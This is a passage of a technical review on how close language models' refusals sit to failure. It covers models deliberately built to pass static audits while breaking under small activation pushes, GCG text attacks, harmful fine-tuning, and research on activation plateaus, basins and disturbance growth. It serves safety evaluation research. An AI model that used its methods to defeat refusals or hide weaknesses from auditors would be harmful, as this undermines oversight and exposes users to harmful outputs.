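The fixed direction runs from the original model's average activation to that of the openly harmful version. At layer 13, the middle layer, a push along it of 6 percent of the activation's length raised the constructed Gemma's compliance from 0 to 96 percent. It had no such effect at any other layer tested. The push also worked at three neighbouring layers in Llama and at four in Qwen. Jiang and colleagues treat this result only as confirmation, because they had built the models to respond to such a push. They also tried several push sizes, which gives a rough fixed-direction margin. The constructed Llama complied on 75 percent of prompts with a push of 3 percent, so its margin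 in this direction is below 0.03 for most prompts.

For Gemma, the fixed push worked on 96 percent of prompts, while the search found a successful push on only 54 percent. The difference may be partly due to the prompts, since the fixed-direction test used only the first 24 of the 100. But the search could have used the same direction, so it probably missed pushes that would have worked. It may have missed some on the original models too, so the original Gemma's 3 percent is a lower bound on how often a push of this size can succeed.

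Random pushes also became less useful as a control at larger sizes. A random push of 24 percent of the activation's length still had no effect on the constructed Gemma and Llama, but made the constructed Qwen comply on 92 percent of prompts at its most sensitive layer. The claim that Qwen's weakness is specific to one direction therefore holds only for smaller pushes.

#### Fine-tuning and text

Harmful fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of compliance. The constructed models reached 80 percent compliance at step 5 in all three runs, while the originals took between 10 and 25 steps on average. Jiang and colleagues interpret the identical results as evidence of a stable property, but they measured compliance only every five steps. Step 5 was the earliest result they could record, so the runs may have differed in ways the test could not detect. The constructed models also failed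 sooner than the originals on harmful examples from a source not used to build them: Gemma took 13.3 steps instead of 20, Llama 5 instead of 11.7, and Qwen 5 instead of 18.3.

Jiang and colleagues also ran GCG, the automated text search that Gu and colleagues combined with random pushes, but only on Llama. It succeeded on 13 of 25 prompts (52 percent) for the constructed model and 4 of 25 (16 percent) for the original. This is the study's best evidence that a thin latent margin can make a model easier to attack through its prompt. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that prompting alone can generally exploit the weakness, and one pair of models could not establish that.

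#### How far to trust the judge

The compliance rates come from the 13-billion-parameter HarmBench classifier, except those in the fine-tuning test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared this judge and three others with human labels on answers produced by attacks, and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The answers were unusually hard to judge because the study used only those that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. People considered 1,437 of these 6,642 answers harmful.

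Using the same judge on the original and constructed models removes errors that affect both equally, but not errors that occur mainly after a successful push. Such errors could inflate the 54 to 86 percent rates without affecting the controls. Human labels for a sample of the pushed answers would show how large this problem is.

### Where the constructed models' refusals come from

To see how the models could refuse so reliably and fail so easily, Jiang and colleagues measured where the activation at the prompt's last token fell on the line from the original model (0) to the openly harmful one (1). At the middle layer, the constructed models' activations were at 0.98 or 0.99, even on prompts the models went on to refuse. By the last layer, the activations had moved back to 0.10 for Gemma, 0.41 for Llama and 0.14 for Qwen.

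The later layers thus bring the activation most of the way back before the model answers. With a targeted 6 percent push at the middle layer, the constructed models' final values were 0.52, 0.92 and 0.90. A random push had little effect, and the targeted push left the original models at 0.05 or below. In the constructed models, the activation has almost reached the harmful end before the push, so the push mostly interferes with the late correction.

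Another experiment supports this explanation. Jiang and colleagues copied the constructed models' middle-layer activations into the original models, whose later layers had not learned the correction. The original Gemma, Llama and Qwen models then complied with 17, 55 and 43 percent of 60 prompts, compared with 0, 2 and 13 percent when the researchers inserted the models' own activations. Nearly all the answers were coherent, so broken text does not explain the increase.

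These measurements also weaken the claim that static audits of activations cannot find the problem. Jiang and colleagues point out that their scale requires a harmful version of the model, which an ordinary auditor would not have. But an auditor with the original model could compare the two models' activations at the end of the prompt and would see a large shift at the middle layer. Developers often start from a public model, so this comparison is sometimes possible. One fixed probe missed the weakness in the study, but other static tests might have found it.

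### The Latent Vulnerability Score

Jiang and colleagues also wanted a number for how much safety a model loses for a given amount of push. Their Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS) is

LVS = (drop in harmlessness) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation and a reward model scores the harmlessness of the answer before and after it. If the answer becomes safer, the drop counts as zero. The small constant prevents division by zero, and the logarithm keeps a few very long perturbations from dominating the results. Each model's score is the median over 24 prompts.

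At the middle layer, the constructed models' medians were 2.5 to 3.1 times those of the originals. The median rose from 0.22 to 0.56 for Gemma, from 0.23 to 0.71 for Llama and from 0.08 to 0.22 for Qwen. For Qwen, though, a prompt-by-prompt comparison could not rule out a difference of zero.

The LVS ranks each pair of models in the expected order, but it doesn't measure the distance to the point where refusal fails. Suppose an answer's harmlessness falls by 2. If the perturbation has length 10, the score is 2 / log(11), or 0.83. If the same drop takes a perturbation of length 100, the score is 2 / log(101), or 0.43. Making the perturbation ten times as long only cuts the score by about half. The score can also be positive when the model never complies, since any drop in harmlessness counts.

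Changing the scale of the activations also changes the score. If everything in a model's residual stream were multiplied by ten, the usual normalisation before each layer would cancel the factor, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows, and the model would write the same text apart from rounding effects. But a perturbation would have to be ten times as long to have the same effect, although its size relative to the activations would not change. A score of 0.83 at length 10 would therefore become 0.43 at length 100.

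At the embedding layer, where tokens first become vectors, the constructed Llama's LVS reached 25.4, while Gemma's stayed below 1. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the embeddings. LVS divides the drop by the length of the perturbation, so a very short perturbation can produce a high score. For example, a drop of 2 at length 0.08 gives a score of about 26.

Prompt length also affects the score, because ‖δ‖ combines the perturbations at every token. If each token's perturbation has norm 10, ‖δ‖ is 50 for a prompt of 25 tokens and 100 for a prompt of 100 tokens. The same drop of 2 then scores 0.51 on the short prompt and 0.43 on the long one.

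A low score can also mean either that a model stays safe under perturbation or that it was already harmful without it. The openly harmful models scored near zero for the second reason. Jiang and colleagues therefore read the LVS alongside the unperturbed results and compare scores only between versions of the same model.

### Five released models

Jiang and colleagues also looked for similar weaknesses in five public models they had not altered, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 60 harmful prompts. One was Dolphin, a Llama model whose makers had removed its safety training. Another was Llama-3-8B-RR, whose developers had hardened its internal representations against attack.

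| Model | No push | Optimised push | Random push | 6% along refusal direction | 6% in random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B-RR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Among the four models with safety training, only Qwen2.5-7B responded significantly more to a targeted push than to a random one. It complied with 16 of 60 prompts under a 6 percent push against refusal, compared with 8 under a push in a random direction. On all eight prompts where the results differed, Qwen complied only under the targeted push (p = 0.008). At 12 percent, the same was true of all eleven prompts where the results differed (p = 0.001), which would remain significant after correcting for testing several models and push sizes. The effect is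 still modest, because Qwen complied with nine of the prompts without any push.

The survey could have missed a weakness like the one in the constructed models. Public models don't have an openly harmful counterpart, so Jiang and colleagues used each model's own refusal direction instead. They do not report whether pushing along that direction would have exposed the weakness in the constructed models. The optimised search did not need such a direction and found little, but its results on Gemma 2 2B suggest that it can miss pushes that stop a model refusing.

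The hardened Llama's failure rate was zero in every test. With only 60 prompts, the true rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 6 percent, even for these same pushes. A better search might also find pushes that cause many more failures. The model's developers had reported that an attack on its input embeddings succeeded 9.6 percent of the time. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised this to 51.7 percent by improving the search, and to 100 percent by checking 20 answers for each prompt. Their attack had no size limit, so it does not contradict the zero failure rate under small pushes, but it shows how much a measurement of this model can depend on the search.

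### What an existence proof can support

The constructed models show that a model can pass these static audits with a much thinner margin than another model that passes them, but they don't show how common such models are. Jiang and colleagues chose which version of each constructed model to keep partly by how strongly it responded to the known push, and they measured that response on the same 100 prompts as in the optimised test. The text attack and the activation-copying experiment used other prompts.

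The result for the original Qwen 2.5 3B may be the most informative about ordinary models. Nobody built it to fail, yet a 6 percent push made it comply on 48 percent of prompts, compared with 12 percent for random pushes. Its worst-case margin at this layer is therefore at most 0.06 on a substantial share of prompts. The original Gemma, tested in the same way, complied on 3 percent. So ordinary models can differ widely in how easily the same search breaks their refusals, although Qwen's higher compliance without a push was already some evidence that its refusals were weaker.

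#### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. Jiang and colleagues argue that their constructed models would pass a safety case based only on static audits. How serious this error would be depends on who can change the model.

If the weights are public or stolen, an attacker can change the activations directly. But the attacker can also fine-tune the model, which broke the original models within about 25 steps. Taking 25 steps to break instead of five is a weak reason to call the originals safe to release. For open models, a wider latent margin helps a safety case only if the model also resists fine-tuning.

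Users of a closed model can't change its activations, so the latent margin matters to them mainly if it predicts how well the model resists text attacks. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether it does. Among 65 models trained to forget hazardous biology, those more vulnerable to perturbed activations also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. Among nine models mostly trained to refuse, the researchers found no clear correlation, which they attribute to the small number of models. Tampering results did correlate well with one multi-turn text attack. All the models came from Llama-3-8B, so it isn't clear whether the pattern holds for other models.

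Che and colleagues defend such tests by citing the engineering principle that a safety-critical structure should withstand more stress in testing than anyone expects in use. A bridge engineer can calculate how a test load compares with the expected traffic, but nobody can yet convert a 6 percent push into an equivalent strength of text attack. Until then, a latent test can expose a weakness for developers to investigate, but passing it adds only limited support to a claim that users cannot break the model.

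#### Who can run the test

Measuring a latent margin requires changing activations, and an optimised search also requires gradients, which indicate how each small change would affect the output. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators can often only send prompts and read the outputs (black-box access). Full white-box access would include activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune.

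Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, also use the term "audit gap", but for the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a rule requires and the access independent evaluators have. They want evaluators to supplement behavioural tests with linear probes, activation patching (copying activations from one run into another) and comparisons of a model before and after training. Evaluators have reason to choose carefully among these methods, because a linear probe missed the weakness in the constructed models, while patching exposed it. Comparing activations before and after training would probably have exposed it too.

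Developers already use steering in some safety tests of their strongest models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed representations in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview linked to recognising a test, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat. Apollo Research, which evaluates such models for developers, wants outside evaluators to have equivalent access. It notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already includes activations, gradients and logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next token) in adequate access for in-house evaluators, where appropriate.

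Companies worry that such access would expose trade secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes running the tests on secure hardware, through an interface that returns analytical signals without revealing the weights. To measure a latent margin, evaluators would also need the interface to let them alter activations and see how the model's answers change. With read-only access, they could run the fixed probe, which missed the weakness, but couldn't make the activation changes that revealed it.

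## Flat regions and basins around activations

In the models that Jiang and colleagues built to refuse with little margin, the later layers moved each activation most of the way back from the harmful end before the model answered. In ordinary models, the later layers also often compute almost the same thing as before when a researcher slightly changes an activation at an early layer. An activation plateau is the region around an activation where such changes have little effect. A refusal should survive any push that stays on its plateau, so the distance to the plateau's edge is a rough lower limit on the margin in the direction tested, while a successful search for a push that breaks the refusal gives an upper limit.

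### Plateaus and stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, described plateaus in the 2019 model GPT-2 small. They took ten-token texts and, near the start of the model, rotated the last token's activation towards a random direction without changing its length. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees (phase margins are also measured in degrees). They found no plateau when they started from random vectors instead of real activations.

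Turning an activation by an angle α at constant length moves it by 2 sin(α/2) times its length, so a 40-degree turn moves it by 0.68 times its length. Optimised pushes less than a tenth as large ended many of the original Qwen 2.5 3B's refusals. The two experiments used different models and layers, and Jiang and colleagues pushed every prompt token at once. Still, a wide plateau in random directions doesn't guarantee a wide margin in the worst direction.

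Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that the output changed sooner when they pushed an activation towards another real activation than towards a random one. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern over 1,000 pushes of each kind. On average, the output changed most sharply when the relative size of the push was about 0.37 towards real activations and 0.47 towards random ones. But *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) then proposed a better random baseline, and Heimersheim now thinks that flaws in the old one may largely explain the original difference. Refusal directions also come from real activations, so a random vector could be a misleading control for them too.

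The evidence for the plateaus themselves is stronger. Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder features, matching how often the features occur and how they relate to one another. These artificial activations still had less pronounced plateaus than real ones.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts, A and B, and replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with points on the straight line from A's activation to B's. For unrelated prompts, the output typically stayed close to A's, jumped, and then stayed close to B's. They call the flat parts stable regions. Hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer could switch sign while the output jumped only once, so a stable region is far larger than the small pieces on which a network is close to linear.

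They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of prompts. In untrained models, the output changed at a nearly constant rate along the line. The jump grew steeper during training and was steeper in larger models of both families tested, OLMo and Qwen2. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

These regions may have more to do with individual tokens than with the meaning of a prompt. In Qwen2-0.5B, the prompt pairs with the most gradual changes consistently ended in the same token, while those with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. After one layer, the activation at the last token probably still reflects mainly that token's identity. A chat model's harmful and harmless prompts all end in the same marker tokens, so an experiment on refusal would have to interpolate at a later layer, where the activation reflects more of the request. Janiak and colleagues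 found a smoother but still clear jump when they interpolated at layer 7 in Qwen2-1.5B.

A sharper boundary makes the margin harder to estimate from small pushes, and it isn't necessarily further away. Suppose a refusal score of 10 falls by 0.1 per unit of push on the plateau, then collapses after 5 units. The formula for a flat boundary divides the score by the slope and gives a margin of 100, twenty times too large. Gradient-based searches can have the same problem, because the gradient on a plateau may give little information about where the edge is.

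### How layers flatten a region

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the effect through GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them, and the number of layers between the change and the measurement mattered most. The plateaus remained when they held the attention outputs fixed but disappeared when they held the MLP outputs fixed. The MLPs were also most sensitive to their input at the boundary.

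A toy calculation shows how small effects build up over layers. Let x be a position between two activations, from 0 to 1, and let each layer replace x with 3x² − 2x³, which moves it towards the nearer end. A point that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.22, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.005 over four layers, while one that starts at 0.7 ends at 0.995. The boundary stays at 0.5, but each layer stretches small differences there by a factor of 1.5, which makes the boundary about 5 times steeper after four layers and 58 times steeper after ten.

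Layers can also shrink a disturbance without creating a plateau. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's contribution partly reverses the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The correction grows roughly in proportion to what the previous layer wrote. If every layer removed a fifth of any disturbance, 33 percent would remain after five layers whether the disturbance was large or small, so there would be no flat region or edge. GPT-2 and Phi also lack this mechanism, yet other researchers have seen plateaus or stable regions in both families, so it can't be the general explanation for them.

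Evidence that a disturbance fades is therefore not enough to establish a plateau. For example, *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), a paper on whether models can report changes to their own activations, reports that the component along an injected vector decays exponentially over the following layers, which is what proportional damping would produce.

In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report, one reader argued that plateaus need no special theory. The reader reasoned that a well-trained model should give the same answer to slightly different versions of an input, so its output can't change much around real activations. Heimersheim replied that the model would still need some kind of error correction to produce these results. Both can be right, because the reader was explaining why a model would need plateaus, while Heimersheim was addressing how it produces them.

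### Feature-specific error correction

Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions, which researchers call superposition. Each active feature then leaks slightly into the others. According to one theory of error correction, a model that computes with such features has to suppress the leaks but still respond to the features themselves, so it should react less to a push spread over several features than to an equally long push along one. Ordinary robustness does not imply this difference.

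Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in June 2026. They turned an activation a towards a perpendicular direction d of length 1:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · d

They usually did this at layer 2 and measured how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short web texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which this movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they found the largest movement that each direction could cause alone and set the threshold at half the smaller of the two. They first tried one threshold for all directions, but the directions differed too much in sensitivity, by up to a factor of about 70 on one measure. Because each pair has its own threshold, plateau-breaking angles from different pairs are not directly comparable.

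They then measured the angle for mixtures of the two directions. If φ sets the mixture, from 0 degrees (only the first) to 90 degrees (only the second), and α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions, they fitted

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This curve is a superellipse. With p = 2 it is an ordinary ellipse, and as p grows it bulges outwards until it becomes a rectangle. For two equally sensitive directions in an even mixture, φ is 45 degrees and each term must equal one half, which gives

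sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

With p = 2 the ratio is 1, so the mixture works as well as either direction alone. With p = 2.3 the ratio is about 1.05, so the mixture has to go about 5 percent further. If each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30 degrees, the mixture breaks it at about 31.5 degrees. The ratio cannot exceed √2 (about 1.41), the value it would have if the model responded only to the larger of the two components.

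Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared six kinds of direction in Gemma-2-9B:

| Direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Optimised for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Difference between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
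| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |
| Main directions of variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |

The directions in the first row are computed the same way as a refusal direction. The directions in the fourth row are the strictest control because they are also differences between real activations and lack only a shared concept. The first row stayed above 2 in all six models tested, and when the researchers changed the layer, the threshold or how they measured the effect.

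The effect is small but well supported. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the meaningful directions towards random ones, the exponent p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. In a small artificial network whose true features they knew, those features had exponents of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to them had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6. A language model's true features may therefore have higher exponents than the estimated directions.

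It is less certain that error correction causes the plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus could instead reflect a learned robustness, or a mechanism that returns activations to a curved surface where real activations lie. In preliminary experiments, they also found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features.

### What this implies for a single refusal direction

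Refusal was one of the 33 concepts behind the first row of the table, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pooled its results with the others. They used five-token fragments of web text rather than requests that a model refuses. The threshold also responds to any large change downstream, so a push could break the plateau without removing the refusal, for instance by changing the language the refusal is written in.

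If the boundary between refusing and complying had the same shape, testing each direction separately would be fairly safe. With p above 2, unlike in the satellite example, no mixture of two directions would reach the boundary at a shorter distance than the more sensitive of the two. If an estimated refusal direction were actually an even blend of two equally sensitive directions, measuring along it would overstate the margin by about 5 percent at p = 2.3 and by 12 to 15 percent at the artificial network's exponents. These errors are small compared with the differences between layers and between judges in the refusal experiments.

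The boundary could also be flat, in which case mixing directions would help an attacker. Suppose two perpendicular directions each end a refusal after one unit of push and their effects add up. The boundary is then the line x + y = 1, which is the superellipse with p = 1, and an even mixture reaches it after only 0.71 units. Testing the directions separately would overstate the margin by 41 percent, and by more if there were more such directions. This matters because Wang and colleagues found several distinct directions that control safety refusals about equally well. Researchers could find out whether the boundary is flat by fitting a superellipse to the pushes that turn refusals into compliance.

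### Basins between natural activations

In October 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities extended this kind of rotation to the full circle. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, take an activation x and a perpendicular direction u of length 1, and send every point of this circle through a block of layers:

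γ(θ) = ‖x‖ · (cos θ · x/‖x‖ + sin θ · u)

They then measure the speed, which is how far the block's output moves per small step in θ. Where the speed is low, the layers keep neighbouring points closer together than elsewhere on the circle. They call a low-speed stretch a basin, and a peak in speed between two basins is a velocity barrier. With a second direction, the circle becomes a sphere, and they make an expansion map by colouring each point according to how much the layers stretch the area around it.

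Their firmest results compare activations from real text with synthetic ones. The synthetic activations hardest to tell from real ones were random samples with the same mean and covariance. In three models, real activations usually grew in length as they passed through a layer, while synthetic ones often shrank. At the best layer, a random real activation grew more than a random synthetic one 96.5 percent of the time for Qwen 3 8B, 98.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 99.7 percent for OLMo 3 7B. At some early and late layers, the figure was close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

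Velocity barriers also distinguish real activations from synthetic ones. Finlayson and colleagues usually found a barrier between two real activations on a circle through them after a few layers (16 to 19 in Llama), whereas two synthetic activations tended to share one basin. In 128 new pairs of real activations, barrier height alone separated real from synthetic pairs 94 to 99.6 percent of the time, by the same measure. The speed after a single layer showed no such difference. For some experiments, the researchers removed all preceding text except the marker that begins it, to isolate the MLPs, so those results leave out most of what attention would do in a real conversation.

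#### Steering between languages

Finlayson and colleagues tested whether basins affect behaviour by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese at layer 16. Their theory predicts that a steering vector works best if it moves the activation to the bottom of the neighbouring basin, so they chose the strength for each token that would move it there. They compared this with fixed strengths and with the best possible strength for each token. The table shows how often the most probable next token was clearly not Chinese, over 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages.

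| Choice of strength | Wikipedia | Other web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Bottom of the next basin | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The basin method beat the tuned strength on both sets. The 19 percent reduction in the abstract is the fall from 8.2 to 6.6 percent on the other web pages, and the reduction on Wikipedia was about 6 percent. So the position of a basin helps predict what a push will do. But on Wikipedia the method missed most of the possible improvement, so the bottom of the basin was often not the best place for a push to end.

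#### Refusal and compliance

The evidence on refusal comes from a few pictures of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Finlayson and colleagues drew expansion maps at each token of the model's answers to two questions, a benign one about why the sky is blue and a harmful one about poisoning someone. The vertical axis was a refusal direction. When the model answered the benign question, its activations lay in a basin on the compliant side, and many maps showed a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. When it refused the harmful question, many maps showed the reverse.

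They then asked the benign question again and moved only the first answer token's activation into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations at later tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin without being steered there. Arditi and colleagues had induced refusals by steering less strongly, but at every token.

The activations at later tokens may have stayed in the refusal basin only because of the text. Once a model has written the first word of a refusal, that word becomes part of its input and makes a refusal a likely continuation. An experimenter could test this by inserting the same first word without steering and checking where the later activations fall. Pushing the activations at the first token by the same amount in a random direction would also show whether the refusal basin matters or whether any strong push can produce a refusal.

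The experiment also turned an answer into a refusal, whereas a latent margin concerns the change from refusal to answer. Finlayson and colleagues don't report moving a refusal into the compliance basin. In their maps, the basin the model is using is generally deeper than the alternative, so the push needed to end a refusal could be quite different from the push needed to start one.

### Are the basins attractors?

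Finlayson and colleagues call the basins "attracting". In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches as the same rule acts on it repeatedly. But a forward pass uses each layer once, each layer follows a different rule, and the clearest barriers in Llama come from a block of only four layers. The two ends in the toy calculation above are true attractors if the rule repeats forever, but a model has too few layers to show this long-run behavior. After four layers, a point that starts at 0.45 has only reached 0.26.

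Low speed is also relative. If a block doubles small distances inside a region and multiplies them by six outside it, the region looks like a basin on an expansion map, even though neighbouring activations inside it move apart. To show attraction, an experimenter would have to disturb an activation and check whether it returns to its undisturbed path. Finlayson and colleagues have some evidence of this kind, since the growth in length of synthetic activations approached that of real ones over successive layers. But growth in length is a single number, and two activations can have the same growth while representing completely different things.

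Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) ran a more direct test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Transformer Dynamics*. They moved the activation for one prompt to points on a two-dimensional grid and followed its path through the later layers. They describe the dynamics in the lower layers as "attractor-like", but the activation often did not return to its original path, and whether it did depended on the layer and the starting point. "Plateau" or "region of compression" describes these findings without implying that activations always return. "Attractor" fits better in studies of conversations, where a model repeatedly reads its own output.

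### Could barrier height serve as a margin?

The height of a velocity barrier between refusal and compliance measures how strongly the layers stretch activations at the boundary. It doesn't measure how far away the boundary is, so a higher barrier does not by itself show that a model is more robust or safer. In the toy calculation, the barrier is more than ten times as high with ten layers as with four, but the distance to it is 0.5 in both cases. Height also depends on the scale of the activations, so comparing models would require correcting for scale.

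The angle at which the barrier peaks is a better candidate, since it converts directly into a relative size. For example, a barrier at 20 degrees corresponds to a push of 0.35. It would still be only a fixed-direction measure. Finlayson and colleagues found barriers between real activations from randomly chosen text, so not every barrier separates refusal from compliance.

Any such measure would have to predict how strong a push is needed to change the model's behaviour. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tests this for a different geometric quantity, the density of features around a sparse autoencoder feature. Density was related to the strength needed to steer a feature, but the relation was weaker in layers closer to the output. At a late layer of the smaller model, activations were about 2.5 times as long as two layers earlier, so the same steering settings pushed about 2.5 times as hard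 and the text broke down.

Researchers could record the angle and height of the barrier on many refused prompts, then measure the smallest push along the same direction that produces compliance. The pairs of models from Jiang and colleagues would be a good first test. At the middle layer, the barrier should be much closer in the constructed models than in the originals. If it isn't, the barrier's position doesn't measure the margin.

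## Whether disturbances grow or fade across layers, tokens and turns

Some researchers follow a disturbance and measure whether it grows or fades over a model's layers, the tokens of an answer or the turns of a conversation. They often use tools from the study of chaos. Little of this work concerns refusal, and only two of the studies in this section use harmful requests. One trains small models to keep refusing, and the other maps the prompts to which models give harmful answers. The rest use factual questions, debates or ordinary text. They suggest ways a refusal might fail, but they don't measure how easily one does.

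### The finite-time Lyapunov exponent

Suppose a researcher changes an activation by 0.01 and finds that the difference has grown to 0.08 after 20 layers. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average growth rate:

λ = ln(final size / initial size) / number of layers = ln(8) / 20 = 0.10 per layer

On average, the disturbance grew by about 11 percent per layer. A negative exponent would mean that it shrank. Disturbances grow at different rates in different directions, and the largest exponent measures growth in the fastest-growing direction.

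The textbook definition of a Lyapunov exponent takes the limit as the initial disturbance shrinks to zero and the number of steps goes to infinity. When each layer is a step, a model of fixed depth has only finitely many steps, so the second limit does not exist. Running the layers repeatedly would create a limit, but for a different system from the one that answers prompts. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a review of about 200 papers, Farid (2026) therefore accepts only finite-time exponents for layers.

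A finite-time exponent depends on where the measurement starts and stops. For example, a disturbance might grow eightfold over the first 8 layers of a 28-layer model, stay the same size, and then halve over the last 4. Its exponent would be 0.26 over the first 8 layers, 0.05 over the whole model and −0.17 over the last 4.

The measured growth of a disturbance also depends on whether the researcher allows for growth in the activations themselves. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) found in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* that activations in Qwen2-14B, a 40-layer model, lengthen by about 8 percent per layer from layer 10 almost to the end, or by a factor of about 4.5 over 20 layers. A disturbance that grew eightfold over the same layers would have grown only 1.8 times relative to the activation, and its exponent would fall from 0.10 to 0.03.

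### Measurements across layers

Li, Leng and colleagues call their version of the exponent a quasi-Lyapunov exponent. To illustrate it on one short input, "Cats are animals", they slightly changed one number in an activation and recorded how much each number in the next layer's output changed. In early layers most numbers changed by less than the original disturbance, and in deep layers many changed by more. They conclude that the early layers converge and the deep layers contain chaotic regions.

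This way of counting can classify growth as convergence. If a change of 0.01 in one number becomes a change of 0.001 in each of the model's 5,120 numbers, every one counts as convergent. But the disturbance then has a length of 0.001 × √5120, or about 0.07, which is about seven times its original length.

A second experiment zeroed the 5 percent of numbers closest to zero in every layer's output. Accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20 percent. The model is therefore sensitive to this change, but because the experiment repeated it at every layer, the result can't show that a single small disturbance grows.

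In July 2026, Jaca, Török and Benedek reported almost the opposite pattern in *Chaos in reason*. They slightly disturbed one token's vector in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and measured the total length of the disturbance after each layer. It grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. They found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini. Attention and the MLPs could both amplify a disturbance at nearly every layer, while normalisation counteracted this amplification. In the middle layers, doubling the initial disturbance almost exactly doubled the resulting disturbance, so these disturbances were probably too small to reach the abrupt edge of an activation plateau.

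The two studies used different models, but their different methods may be enough to explain the conflict. Total length is the more useful measure for questions about margins, since most researchers also use it to measure the activation change that ends a refusal.

Farid tracked the exponents through the training of two small Pythia models, using eight prompts of 16 tokens. The layer exponent in the table measures how much each layer stretches its most sensitive direction, corrected for the growth of the activation and averaged over layers. The whole-model exponent follows the direction that grows most from the first layer to the last, without that correction. The alignment ratio would be 1 if each layer's most stretched output direction matched the next layer's most sensitive direction.

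| Model | Layer exponent, before → after training | Whole-model exponent | Alignment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (6 layers) | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.87 → 1.1 | 0.67 → 0.36 |
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 0.59 → 2.17 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

Training made the individual layers much more sensitive but the whole model only slightly more so, because the layers' sensitive directions became less aligned. In the trained Pythia-70M, an exponent of 1.1 per layer means that a disturbance in the most sensitive direction grows about 700-fold over six layers. Multiplying the six layers' maximum stretches would give roughly 90 million, because the product ignores this misalignment. Lipschitz certificates for deep networks are loose for the same reason. Farid leaves open whether the alignment ratio predicts how robust a model is.

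### Why growth does not measure the margin

A positive exponent shows that nearby activations spread apart. It doesn't show how far an activation is from the boundary between refusing and complying.

In a toy model, each of 20 layers multiplies the first number of an activation by 1.1 and the second by 0.9, and the model refuses if the first number is positive at the end. The largest exponent is ln(1.1), or about 0.095, wherever the activation starts. If it starts at (0.05, 1), a push of just over 0.05 ends the refusal, but if it starts at (5, 1), the push must be just over 5. The exponent doesn't affect the margin, which is the size of push needed to end the refusal, because the layers carry the activation away from the boundary at the same rate as they magnify the push. If refusal depended on the second number instead, disturbances to that number would shrink, but the margin would still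 equal its starting value.

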